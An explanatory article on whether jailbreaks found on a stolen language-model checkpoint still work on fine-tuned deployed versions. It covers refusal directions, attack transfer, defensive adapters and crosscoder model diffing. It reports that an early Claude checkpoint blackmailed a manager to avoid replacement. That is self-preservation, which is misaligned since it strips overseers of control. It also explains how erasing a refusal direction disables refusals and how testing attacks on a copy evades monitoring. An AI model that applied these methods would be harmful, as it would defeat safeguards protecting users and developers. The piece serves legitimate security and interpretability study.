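# How similar fine-tuned models stay to their source, and whether attacks on a stolen checkpoint still work on the deployed version

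## The stolen copy and the deployed model

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Two models of the same design differ only in their weights, so anyone who copies the weights file has copied the model. Developers save the weights many times during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint.

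Companies that sell access to a model usually keep the weights on their own servers, so users can send text and receive text but cannot inspect the model itself. Someone who steals a checkpoint can inspect it, and the developer permanently loses control of that copy. The theft may also put the developer's live service at risk. The thief can search the stolen copy, unobserved, for jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and then try them on the live service.

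Attackers can practice on a stolen checkpoint, but it is seldom identical to the deployed model, because developers and their customers keep training, adapting and compressing a model after any given checkpoint. Whether attacks developed on the checkpoint still work on the deployed model depends on how much of the model's internal workings survive those changes, especially the mechanism behind its refusals.

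### How a model becomes a product

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next word. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* explains why the model learns more than word patterns. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model that predicts text well needs some internal representation of the difference. The result is a pretrained base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper.

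Post-training is the set of stages that turns the pretrained base model into a chat model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on written examples of good answers. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers teach refusal during these stages by including harmful requests in the training material and favouring answers that decline them.

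The order of training stages varies between developers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's openly documented model family, lists pretraining, then "midtraining" on a more selective mix of text, then an extension to longer documents, all before the base model is complete. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning follow. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models, reports that Apertus 1.5 8B, also openly documented, went through reinforcement learning before preference tuning and ended with a separate alignment stage. Commercial developers tend to give less detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanies the release, covers everything after pretraining in one sentence of its account of the model's training.

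Developers alter most chat models before deploying them. A bank might fine-tune one on a few thousand past customer conversations, either by changing the weights themselves or by freezing them and training a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small addition that can change the model's weight matrices in only a few directions. A developer may also add more reinforcement learning to improve a skill such as programming. An engineer may compress the model by storing each weight with fewer bits, perhaps 4 instead of 16, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Compression involves no training, but it slightly changes nearly every weight.

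A variant is a model made by further training or altering a checkpoint, which is called its source checkpoint. A new version of a model is not always a variant of the previous one, because the developer may either continue training the old weights or pretrain a new model from scratch and keep the product name. The version number is not enough to tell which.

### Activations, directions and refusal

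As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each word or fragment of a word. These lists are the model's activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as standing between the words going in and the words coming out. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, while the activations change. Two models with different weights can still have nearly the same activations when they process the same sentence, and researchers usually check for this similarity when they ask whether a variant still resembles its source checkpoint internally.

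A list of numbers is also a position in a space that has as many dimensions as the list has entries. Much research on language models rests on the idea that a recognisable concept corresponds to a direction in that space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace part of the idea's appeal to a finding from 2013 about the lists that a network had learned for individual words. Subtract the list for "king" from the list for "queen", and the difference comes out close to the difference between "woman" and "man". So there is one list of numbers, *v*, for which

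queen ≈ king + *v*

and the same *v* leads from "man" to the neighbourhood of "woman". Here *v* is a direction, and the concept it stands for is gender. Researchers call a direction of this kind a feature.

The idea that models represent concepts as directions has limits. Lee and colleagues report that one set of word representations solved 75% of the analogies on one test and fewer than 30% on a larger one. Some concepts do not lie along a line; researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Evidence for a direction is also specific to the model, layer and test texts used, and may not hold for a model trained on other data. A variant shares most of its training history with its source checkpoint, so a direction is more likely to carry over, but this has to be measured each time.

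For a thief, the most interesting direction is the refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model, comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests revealed one direction that largely controlled whether the model refused. Erasing it from the activations mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a version of Google's Gemma declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Refusal probably involves more than one direction, though. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a distinct direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusing for safety reasons and refusing because a request is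 too vague, although pushing a model along any of them had much the same overall effect on how readily it refused.

### What a thief gains

In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) classify attackers by their access to the target model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can inspect everything inside the model. A black-box attacker can send requests and read the replies. A no-box attacker gets no feedback from the target while preparing the attack.

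A thief has white-box access to the stolen copy but usually only an ordinary user's black-box access to the deployed model. The difference is large because a live service keeps records. Anthropic states on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that it retains users' traffic for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. If someone tries ten thousand suspicious inputs on such a service, the company has a record of them and can close the account or fix the weakness. The thief can test the stolen copy unobserved and without limit, reading the activations at every attempt, and then try only the few best inputs on the live service. The thief can also fine-tune the copy on other data to make rough stand-ins for the deployed model, which Tan and colleagues allow their attacker to do.

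A thief who only wants harmful answers has little need for the deployed model. The result of Arditi and colleagues implies that anyone who holds a chat model's weights can largely switch off its refusals without a jailbreak. The deployed model is still worth attacking if it has something the copy lacks, such as abilities gained in later training or connections to private data and to tools that act on a company's systems. Running a very large model also takes expensive hardware, and a thief may be able to afford enough for testing but not for heavy use.

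Attack transfer is when an attack developed on one model also works on another. Tan and colleagues measure it by the transfer success rate, the share of all attempted attacks that succeed on both the source checkpoint and the variant. A separate classifier model judges whether each reply is harmful. Suppose an attacker prepares 100 inputs, 60 of them work on the source checkpoint, and 45 of those 60 also work on the variant. The transfer success rate is 45%, although three quarters of the inputs that worked on the source also worked on the variant. A low rate can therefore mean that fine-tuning stopped the attacks from working or that few of them worked on the source checkpoint.

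This setting resembles theft, except that the developer released the source checkpoint publicly. A company then fine-tunes it on private data. The attacker knows which checkpoint the deployed model came from, but knows nothing about the data or the fine-tuning method and cannot query the deployed model. This makes the attack harder than it would be for a real thief, who could usually open an account and test attacks on the deployed model. The setting is easier in another way, because a commercial service may surround its model with filters that a test on the bare weights doesn't include.

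### How the stolen copy and the deployed model can be related

In the simplest case, the thief holds an ancestor of the deployed model, either the source checkpoint or an earlier checkpoint on the same line of training. The deployed model may still behave differently from its ancestor. In one staged scenario, Anthropic had an early, unreleased checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4.5 play an e-mail assistant that came across a plan to replace it and compromising information about the manager in charge. The checkpoint resorted to blackmail 22% of the time, while the released model rarely does. Developers also produce versions they never mean to sell, such as a "helpful-only" version made during the training of Fable 5.1, which according to Anthropic included no safeguards at all. A thief who took a checkpoint like that would have a very close relative of the product but no refusals to practise getting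 past.

The stolen copy may also be a sibling of the deployed model, meaning that both were trained from a common ancestor. How much siblings have in common depends on where their training split. For example, the developers of OLMo 3 7B trained three lines of models from one pretrained base: a "Think" line for explicit reasoning, an "Instruct" line for conversation, and a third line that applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning. *Represented but misread* compares the checkpoints along all three. If a thief stole the Instruct model to attack the Think model, the two would share their pretraining but would have learned to refuse separately. Two models that customers fine-tune from the same chat model are much closer in how they refuse, because both inherit the same refusal training.

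A stolen copy can also fall behind the deployed model as new versions are released. Anthropic launched the first two models in its Fable and Mythos line on 9 June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The system card for version 5.1 followed on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November, so a checkpoint stolen in June would have been two versions behind by mid-November. An outsider could not easily tell how much the weights had changed. Anthropic calls 5.1 "a new large language model", which could mean either fresh pretraining or further training of an earlier model.

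Two products can also run on the same weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise gives Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic was more exact about the previous pair, describing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so some refusals did not depend on Fable's additional safeguards. The phrase "the same underlying model" does not by itself establish whether any of 5.2's safeguards are in the weights.

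An attack developed on a stolen checkpoint can fail even when the deployed model has identical weights. Anthropic explains that when the safeguards on Fable 5.2 flag a query about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable Claude model often answers instead. An input that works on the stolen copy may therefore never get a reply from the model it was designed for.

### Two changes that go by the name "base to fine-tuned"

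Research papers often compare a "base" model with a "fine-tuned" one, but they use these terms differently. Some compare a pretrained model with the chat model made from it. *Represented but misread* does this, setting each pretrained model beside its final post-trained version. Others compare a finished chat model with a copy trained a little more for a particular task. Tan and colleagues make this second kind of comparison, although they call their starting model "pretrained". That model has already been through instruction and safety training and refuses harmful requests.

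The name of the research field, model diffing, blurs the two as well. The field studies what changes inside a model when it is fine-tuned. An explanation on the forum LessWrong traces the phrase to a proposal to review a new model by its differences from the company's previously deployed one, much as programmers review only the altered lines of a program. The same explanation notes that the phrase may also refer specifically to comparing a fine-tuned model with its base.

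Evidence about chat training may not hold for further tuning. Chat training runs through several stages, aims to change how the model responds to almost any input, and installs the refusal mechanism. Further tuning usually involves far less data and starts from a model that already refuses. For many concepts, it is fair to guess that whatever survives chat training will also survive further tuning. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 inherited its internal patterns for emotions from pretraining, and that post-training changed how strongly they activate, increasing "gloomy" and "reflective" and reducing "enthusiastic". Fine-tuning on a bank's few thousand conversations probably wouldn't erase those patterns.

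Refusal is a harder case. Chat training largely creates it, so no one can test whether it survives chat training and then guess from that whether it would survive a smaller change. A brief round of training can also change one mechanism a lot while leaving the rest of the model almost untouched.

In the usual theft case, the deployed model is a further-tuned version of the stolen chat model. The finished chat model is the valuable one to steal, and copies of it sit on the machines that serve customers, whereas developers have no reason to move a pretrained base model off their research systems. Studies of chat training would apply to a thief who stole a base model, but that thief would have no trained refusals to test an attack against.

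## Three views on whether attacks survive fine-tuning

Research on attack transfer supports three views on whether attacks developed on a stolen checkpoint will work on the deployed model. On the inheritance view, they carry over because fine-tuning leaves most of the model unchanged. On the fragility view, they often fail because fine-tuning can alter the few parts an attack depends on. On the choice view, they carry over after ordinary fine-tuning, but a defender can stop them with a small change made for that purpose.

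Each argument concerns the usual theft case, a stolen chat model and its further-tuned variant, and jailbreaks written as text.

### Inheritance

Tan and colleagues argue for inheritance in the case of jailbreaks. Spelled out in steps, the argument is:

1. Fine-tuning starts from the source checkpoint's weights and usually changes them only a little, so the variant processes most inputs much as the source does.
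2. A jailbreak works by moving the model's activations out of the region in which the model treats a request as harmful.
3. Fine-tuning for a task such as customer service gives the model no reason to rearrange that region, so its weak spots stay where they were.
4. An input that gets around the source's refusals will therefore usually get around the variant's refusals too.

Conclusion: attacks developed on a source checkpoint tend to work on its variants, and work better there than attacks developed on unrelated models.

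Tan and colleagues take the first premise largely from earlier research, which found "substantial representational continuity" between a model and its fine-tuned versions. They offer the second and third as a hypothesis to explain their own finding that a simple classifier, using only the source checkpoint's activations, can predict fairly well which jailbreaks will also work on a variant left out of its training. They trained the classifier using other variants of the same source, so the result suggests that much the same attacks still work after different rounds of fine-tuning.

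Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) conclude in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in their safety training. If that is right, adding more safety training to the deployed model may leave the flaw in place. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) similarly trace the weaknesses of merged models, which combine the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same source, to that source.

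Attacks tend to survive fine-tuning, though some will fail on any given variant. Even so, one weakness in a widely used checkpoint could put the whole family of products built on it at risk, including future ones.

### Fragility

The fragility view combines findings from several papers, and no single paper defends all of it. Most of these papers studied something other than a fine-tuned variant of a chat model, and their authors might not accept the conclusion.

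1. Two models can be alike in most respects and still differ sharply in one mechanism.
2. A jailbreak depends on a few particular mechanisms, above all the one behind refusal.
3. Further training can change those mechanisms and little else.
4. An attack string that an automated search has found fits the exact weights of the model it was searched on, so it tolerates little change.

Conclusion: attacks developed on a source checkpoint will often fail on a variant, even one that scores as very similar to its source overall.

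*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest support for the first premise. It compares pretrained base models with the chat models made from them. Post-training hardly changed where the models store facts or the direction that separates true statements from false ones, but it did change the refusal direction. This shows that training can change some parts of a model more than others. However, the comparison covers the stage of training that installs refusal, so it doesn't show whether later fine-tuning would change the refusal direction again.

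For the fourth premise, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines why attacks that defeat one model fail on another. On the source model, a successful attack draws the model's focus away from the words that reveal a harmful purpose. On the target model, the attack is less effective at this, and the model refuses. The paper says such attacks "overfit" the source, meaning they rely too heavily on features specific to that model. Its main example uses two sizes of the same company's chat model, which have separate weights. A fine-tuned variant is far closer to its source, so an overfitted attack has a better chance of still working on it.

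Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested a situation closer to theft in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They developed attacks against one checkpoint of a model that reads both images and text, then tried them on later checkpoints of the same model. The attacks became less effective as training went on. However, these attacks were images, and Schaeffer and colleagues contrast their results with earlier successes in transferring text attacks.

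Attackers can also adapt. Lin and colleagues propose an attack that avoids overfitting, and Tan and colleagues' attack likewise favours inputs likely to work on many variants. When an attack fails after fine-tuning, the cause may therefore be the particular attack more than fine-tuning in general.

### Choice

Researchers who design defences against attack transfer tend to hold the choice view.

1. Ordinary fine-tuning does not target the weaknesses that a source and its variant share, so it mostly leaves them in place.
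2. Attacks carry over because the two models have something specific in common, such as the way they represent harmful requests.
3. A defender can change that common part and little else, and a small low-rank adapter is enough to do it.
4. The thief does not hold the changed model, so cannot search it for new attacks unobserved.

Conclusion: whether attacks from a stolen copy work on the deployed model depends mainly on whether the defender has made such a change.

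Two defences rest on this reasoning. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) trains an adapter that pushes a model's activations on harmful requests away from those of another model. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses an adapter that steers an attacker's automated search towards decoys, which either fail or leave recognisable traces in the attack. Neither paper mainly addresses stolen checkpoints. *AnchorRep* targets attacks that transfer between models of different designs, so its argument applies to the source and its variant only by extension. *TrapSuffix* mainly guards against someone who searches the defended model itself, although the paper also tests attacks developed on the model without the adapter.

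Tan and colleagues also partly hold this view. They argue that variants inherit weaknesses, but they propose that a company secretly rearrange a model's weights before fine-tuning it. They concede that an attacker who had the protected model could approximate the secret rearrangement. The same problem could undermine the fourth premise in general. A thief who copies the deployed weights, including the adapter, also has the defence and can search for ways past it. The defender would then have to change the model again.

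Supporters of the choice view must agree with the inheritance view that attacks survive ordinary fine-tuning, since otherwise nobody would need the defence. They must also agree with the fragility view that a small change can be enough to stop an attack. Both claims can be true only if the kind of change matters more than its size. A task adapter and a defensive adapter may be equally small, but only the defensive one has been trained to alter what the attacks rely on.

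### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is over how much of a model changes during fine-tuning. If nearly all of the source checkpoint's features survive in the variant, and the new ones concern only the new task, that supports the inheritance view. Widespread change, or a small change concentrated in refusal, supports the fragility view. The choice view is compatible with either result, provided that a defender can make a targeted change without damaging the rest of the model.

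Simple counts of new features can be misleading. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) repeated an earlier comparison made with a crosscoder, a tool that breaks two models' activations into features from one shared dictionary. Many features that seemed to exist only in the chat model turned out to be artefacts of how the tool learns. A revised crosscoder still found some chat-specific features.

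The views also differ on whether fine-tuning changes the refusal direction. To test this, researchers can measure the direction in the source checkpoint and erase it from the variant's activations. If the variant stops refusing, it still refuses through the old mechanism, which favours inheritance. If erasing the old direction does little but erasing a newly measured one works, the direction has changed, which favours fragility. Du and colleagues ran a similar test in their study of post-training and found that the pretrained model's direction had limited effect on the chat model, whereas the chat model's direction worked on the pretrained one. The theft case needs the same test on a chat model and its further-tuned variant.

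Fine-tuning might also weaken refusal without moving it. The variant would then answer some harmful requests without a jailbreak. That would be bad for the developer, but it would not show that the variant had inherited a weakness, because the weakness would be new.

The third dispute is whether the similarity between two models predicts how well attacks transfer between them. Angell and colleagues report that both similarity and the strength of the attack on its original model predict transfer. If the inheritance view is right, the relationship should be strong, and a fine-tuned variant should score near the top of the similarity scale because it is so close to its source. Pairs of models that score as nearly identical but show little transfer would favour the fragility view.

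The choice view requires that lowering similarity on purpose also lowers transfer, which a correlation between the two would not establish. Wertheizer and colleagues point to research suggesting that overlapping training data produces both, in which case changing one might not affect the other. Angell and colleagues offer some evidence from raising similarity instead. They trained one model on another's replies to harmless requests, and attacks developed on the trained model then transferred more often to the model that had supplied the replies.

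A short proof by Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, shows why internal similarity may be the wrong thing to measure for text attacks. Suppose a network turns an input *x* into a list of activations φ(*x*), then multiplies them by a list of weights *w* to get its output, *w* · φ(*x*). Now build a second network that remixes the activations with an invertible matrix *Q* and adjusts the weights to compensate:

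φ′(*x*) = *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and *w*′ = *Q*ᵀ*w*

The two outputs, *w*′ · φ′(*x*) and *w* · φ(*x*), are equal for every input, so any attack that changes the input does the same harm to both networks, however different their activations look. If an attacker instead adds a change δ directly to the activations, the effect is *w* · δ in the first network and *w* · (*Q*δ) in the second, and these generally differ.

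A text jailbreak can thus survive a large internal change if the variant still responds to inputs the same way. The proof also weakens the argument for fragility based on image attacks. Gupta and colleagues argue that, in a model built by attaching image-reading parts to a language model, an image acts more like a direct change to the activations than like text. Text attacks may therefore fade more slowly than the results of Schaeffer and colleagues suggest.

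Direct tests, in which researchers develop attacks on a source checkpoint and run them on its variants, should count for more than any measurement of the models' internals. These tests would support the inheritance view if attacks developed on a variant's own source succeed more often than attacks developed on unrelated models, across different tasks and fine-tuning methods. They would support the fragility view if the success rate drops steeply after a little further training. To interpret either result, researchers need to know how often the attacks worked on the source and how often the variant answers the same harmful requests without an attack.

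Some results fit both the inheritance and fragility views. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings designed to hijack AI agents through the material they read. Strings developed on a small Qwen model kept a substantial part, but not all, of their effect on larger Qwen models, and they largely failed on models from other families. Supporters of inheritance can cite the effect that survived within the family, while supporters of fragility can cite the effect that was lost. The larger Qwen models are also only related to the small one and are not fine-tuned variants of it.

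Even if inheritance is right that attacks carry over best from the right source, most of them may still fail. A low success rate might be enough for a thief, who needs only one attack to work. If each of 20 attacks had a one-in-ten chance of working on the deployed model, independently of the others, the chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Attacks made by the same method probably tend to fail together, so the true chance would be lower. For fragility to protect a developer, though, transfer would have to be close to zero, or the failures would have to be strongly linked.

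The last dispute is whether deliberately changing a model protects it from attacks. The choice view would get its strongest support if a defensive adapter stopped attacks that an ordinary task adapter of the same size let through, while the model kept its abilities. If the ordinary adapter stopped them equally well, the result would support the fragility view, because the defender's intent would have made no difference. If a thief could get past the defence by switching to another type of attack, the result would support the inheritance view, because the underlying weakness would remain. Both defence papers acknowledge limits of this kind. *TrapSuffix* excludes attacks that do not rely on automated search, and Wertheizer and colleagues found that an attack that recasts the meaning of a request could partly bypass their defence.

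## Which features survive when a pretrained model becomes a chat model

Researchers studying how much fine-tuning changes a model have examined chat training more closely than any other case. To find out which features survive it, they need a list of each model's features and a way to match the two lists.

### Sparse autoencoders

A model seems to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in a layer's activations. This works because any one text involves only a few concepts, so the directions that represent different concepts can share the same space and rarely interfere. As a result, a single number seldom stands for a single concept, and nobody can read the features directly from the activations.

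A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to pull the features apart. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activations *h* and assigns a strength to every entry in a large dictionary. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Its second half, the decoder, holds one direction for each entry, multiplies the direction by its strength and adds up the results:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

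The *f*s are the strengths and the *d*s are the directions. For a parent's question about cough medicine, the entries for medicine, children and quantities might be active while those for football and French grammar stay at zero.

Researchers train the autoencoder so that its sum of dictionary entries comes close to the real activations while only a few entries fire. They enforce this sparsity either with an L1 penalty, which grows with the strengths of the entries, or with a fixed quota, often about 100 active entries. They don't specify in advance which concepts the entries should represent. They name the entries afterwards by reading the texts on which each one fires, and some entries never make sense. The sum never matches the activations exactly, and researchers call the difference the reconstruction error.

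### Crosscoders

Two autoencoders, trained separately on two models, would produce two unrelated dictionaries. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed building a single dictionary for both models instead. Their tool, the crosscoder, works as follows when it compares a base model with its chat model:

1. Both models read the same text *x*, and the researchers record each model's activations at the same layer.
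2. One encoder reads both sets of activations together and produces a single list of strengths.
3. Two decoders use that one list. The first rebuilds the base model's activations from its own directions, *b*, and the second rebuilds the chat model's from its own directions, *c*.

In symbols, leaving out a constant in each line:

base activations ≈ *f*₁(*x*)*b*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*b*₂ + …

chat activations ≈ *f*₁(*x*)*c*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*c*₂ + …

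A feature fires for both models or for neither, because its strength is the same in both lines. The models can differ only in the feature's two vectors, *b* for the base model and *c* for the chat model. If only the chat model uses a concept, the feature doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activations, so training should shrink *b* to almost nothing. The norms (lengths) of the two vectors, ‖*b*‖ and ‖*c*‖, therefore indicate which model uses the feature.

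The most thorough study of crosscoders on chat training is *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, by Minder, Dumas and colleagues. It compares the norms with a score that runs from 0 to 1, the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖*c*‖ − ‖*b*‖) / max(‖*c*‖, ‖*b*‖))

Suppose a hypothetical feature has a chat vector of norm 2.0 and a base vector of norm 0.1. Dividing the difference, 1.9, by the larger norm gives 0.95, so Δ = ½ × (1 + 0.95) = 0.975. If the feature fires with strength 3, it adds a vector of length 6 to the reconstructed chat activations and one of length 0.3 to the reconstructed base activations. If the base norm were 1.8 instead, Δ would be 0.55.

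Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. The invented feature is chat-only, and the altered version is shared. A feature can count as chat-only even if its base vector is a fifth as long as its chat vector. Features between the bands belong to no class. Other papers use other formulas, so their scores aren't interchangeable. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide one norm by the sum of both, so a feature with a Δ of 0.9 scores 0.83.

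### The first comparisons

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and its base model. The features separated clearly into one shared group and two model-specific groups, which each held between 4,000 and 5,000 features, or about half a percent of the dictionary. For almost all the shared features, the base and chat decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. This is good evidence that the shared features represent the same concepts in both models, because the crosscoder can learn a different direction for each model.

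For a few thousand shared features, however, the directions in the two models had little in common or even opposed each other. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the chat model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate further. They also could not immediately make sense of most of the model-specific features. They presented the work as preliminary, like a talk to colleagues.

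*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights that anyone can download. The crosscoder had 16,384 features, which also fell into a shared group, a group of about 225 specific to the chat model, and a group of about 60 specific to the base model. Nearly all the shared features again had closely aligned vectors.

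One of the base-specific features seemed to fire where an assistant begins to answer an instruction. Pretraining data includes many dialogues with chatbots and phone assistants, and Kissane and colleagues wondered whether chat training has to replace the outdated representations of assistants that a model learns from them.

### Features that only looked new

Both comparisons relied on the norms to identify new features, and Minder and colleagues showed that the norms can mislead. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using equal amounts of web text and chat transcripts. By the norm test, 3,176 features were chat-only. Many were hard to interpret, and the cause turned out to lie in the L1 penalty. For each feature, this penalty charges

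*f* × (‖*b*‖ + ‖*c*‖)

every time the feature fires, and the charge can produce two kinds of false novelty.

In complete shrinkage, the base model also uses a concept, but more weakly than the chat model does, so its vector for the concept should be short but nonzero. The training loss adds a small penalty for that vector each time the feature fires, so training may shrink it to zero even though this makes the reconstruction of the base model slightly worse. The concept then looks new in the chat model, although a trace of it remains in the base model's reconstruction error.

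In latent decoupling ("latent" is the paper's word for a dictionary entry), the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. Where both fire with strength *f*, their combined penalty is *f*‖*b*‖ + *f*‖*c*‖, where *b* and *c* are the concept's directions in the base and chat models. A single shared feature would incur the same penalty, so training has no reason to prefer it, even though it is the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs, in which the two features point in almost the same direction.

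To catch false novelty they devised a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a feature's chat vector and asks how well the same vector, suitably rescaled, explains the base model's activations on the texts where the feature fires. The best scale is the number β that minimises the total squared distance between β*f*(*x*)*c* and the real activations. Calculating it for each model gives a ratio:

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

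A ratio ν near 0 means the base model lacks the concept, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In a simplified case, β is the concept's typical strength multiplied by how often it is present when the feature fires. If a concept had the same strength in both models, but was present every time the feature fired in the chat model and only four times out of five in the base model, ν would be 0.8. The norm test might still have classified that feature as chat-only. Running the same calculation separately on the reconstruction and on its error shows whether decoupling or shrinkage caused the misclassification.

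Minder and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most strongly contributing features across a batch of texts, at an average of 100 per token (a word or word fragment). Training no longer penalizes norms directly, so it doesn't push useful base vectors to zero. The limit on features also discourages decoupling, because splitting a shared concept now uses two places instead of one.

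The effect was large and held for two of Meta's Llama models as well as Gemma. In the table, a false chat-only feature is one whose ratio ν exceeds 0.6.

| Base and chat model | Chat-only features, L1 | False | Chat-only features, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |

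The L1 penalty made the crosscoder miss features that really were new in the chat model, as well as making others look new when they weren't. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ from each Gemma crosscoder and counted those that passed a strict version of the test, with both ratios below 0.2. The BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 and the L1 crosscoder had 13.

The count of 134 probably understates what chat training added to Gemma. A crosscoder can learn only a limited number of features, and its training favors shared features over exclusive ones. In an example from Minder and colleagues, the crosscoder learns a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found the same pressure in Anthropic's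 crosscoders. Features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to mix unrelated meanings, possibly because a feature with a single meaning would not reduce the error enough to be learned. Jiralerspong and Bricken confirmed on synthetic data, where they knew the true features, that crosscoders learn exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones.

Several groups have modified the crosscoder to counter this bias. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model, which recovers more of the truly exclusive concepts but also produces more false ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning. Still, no published count for Gemma suggests that chat training replaced the dictionary. Even under a looser test, with both ratios below 0.4, the BatchTopK crosscoder yields only 979 chat-specific features, about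 1.3% of the total.

A feature can be classed as shared even if its direction changed, because the classification depends only on the norms of its base and chat vectors. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of shared features had base and chat vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.) Most shared features therefore kept roughly the same direction, but the BatchTopK crosscoder, which is the better tool, showed that a sizeable minority changed direction.

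### What the new features do

A few hundred features could matter more than their number suggests, so Minder and colleagues tested how they affect the model's output. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared this hybrid's next-token predictions with those of the real chat model using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ.

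With no features added, the gap between the pretrained and chat models was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens measured as over whole replies. Chat training evidently has much of its effect on how a reply begins. Adding every feature's contribution closed 59% of the gap over whole replies and 78% over those nine tokens.

The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did equally well on this test, but the responsible features could be identified from their norms only in the BatchTopK version. When Minder and colleagues split that version's 3,176 highest-scoring features in half, the top half closed 50% of the early gap and the bottom half closed 6%. About 2% of the dictionary thus accounted for half of what distinguishes the chat model's openings.

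About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that show a chat model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. When Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid the chat model's activations on these tokens alone, and the base model's everywhere else, it came as close to the real chat model as it did with the more chat-specific half of the features, or slightly closer.

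Several other chat-only features concern refusal. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes about groups of people, and a third after the model has refused. Minder and colleagues added each of the first two to the chat model's activations while it processed the question "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions feature, the model declined to give instructions for making cheese at home, citing the need for specific knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotype feature, it warned against stereotypes. In both cases it still went on to discuss cheese.

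The study may give an incomplete picture of which features survive, because the crosscoder's reconstruction error contains much of what makes the chat model different. Over whole replies, giving the hybrid the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed the gap slightly better than giving it the rebuilt part. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that each part closed about 60% of the gap. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because the later layers do not respond to the two parts independently. An autoencoder trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations closed 88% of the gap and found many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder had.

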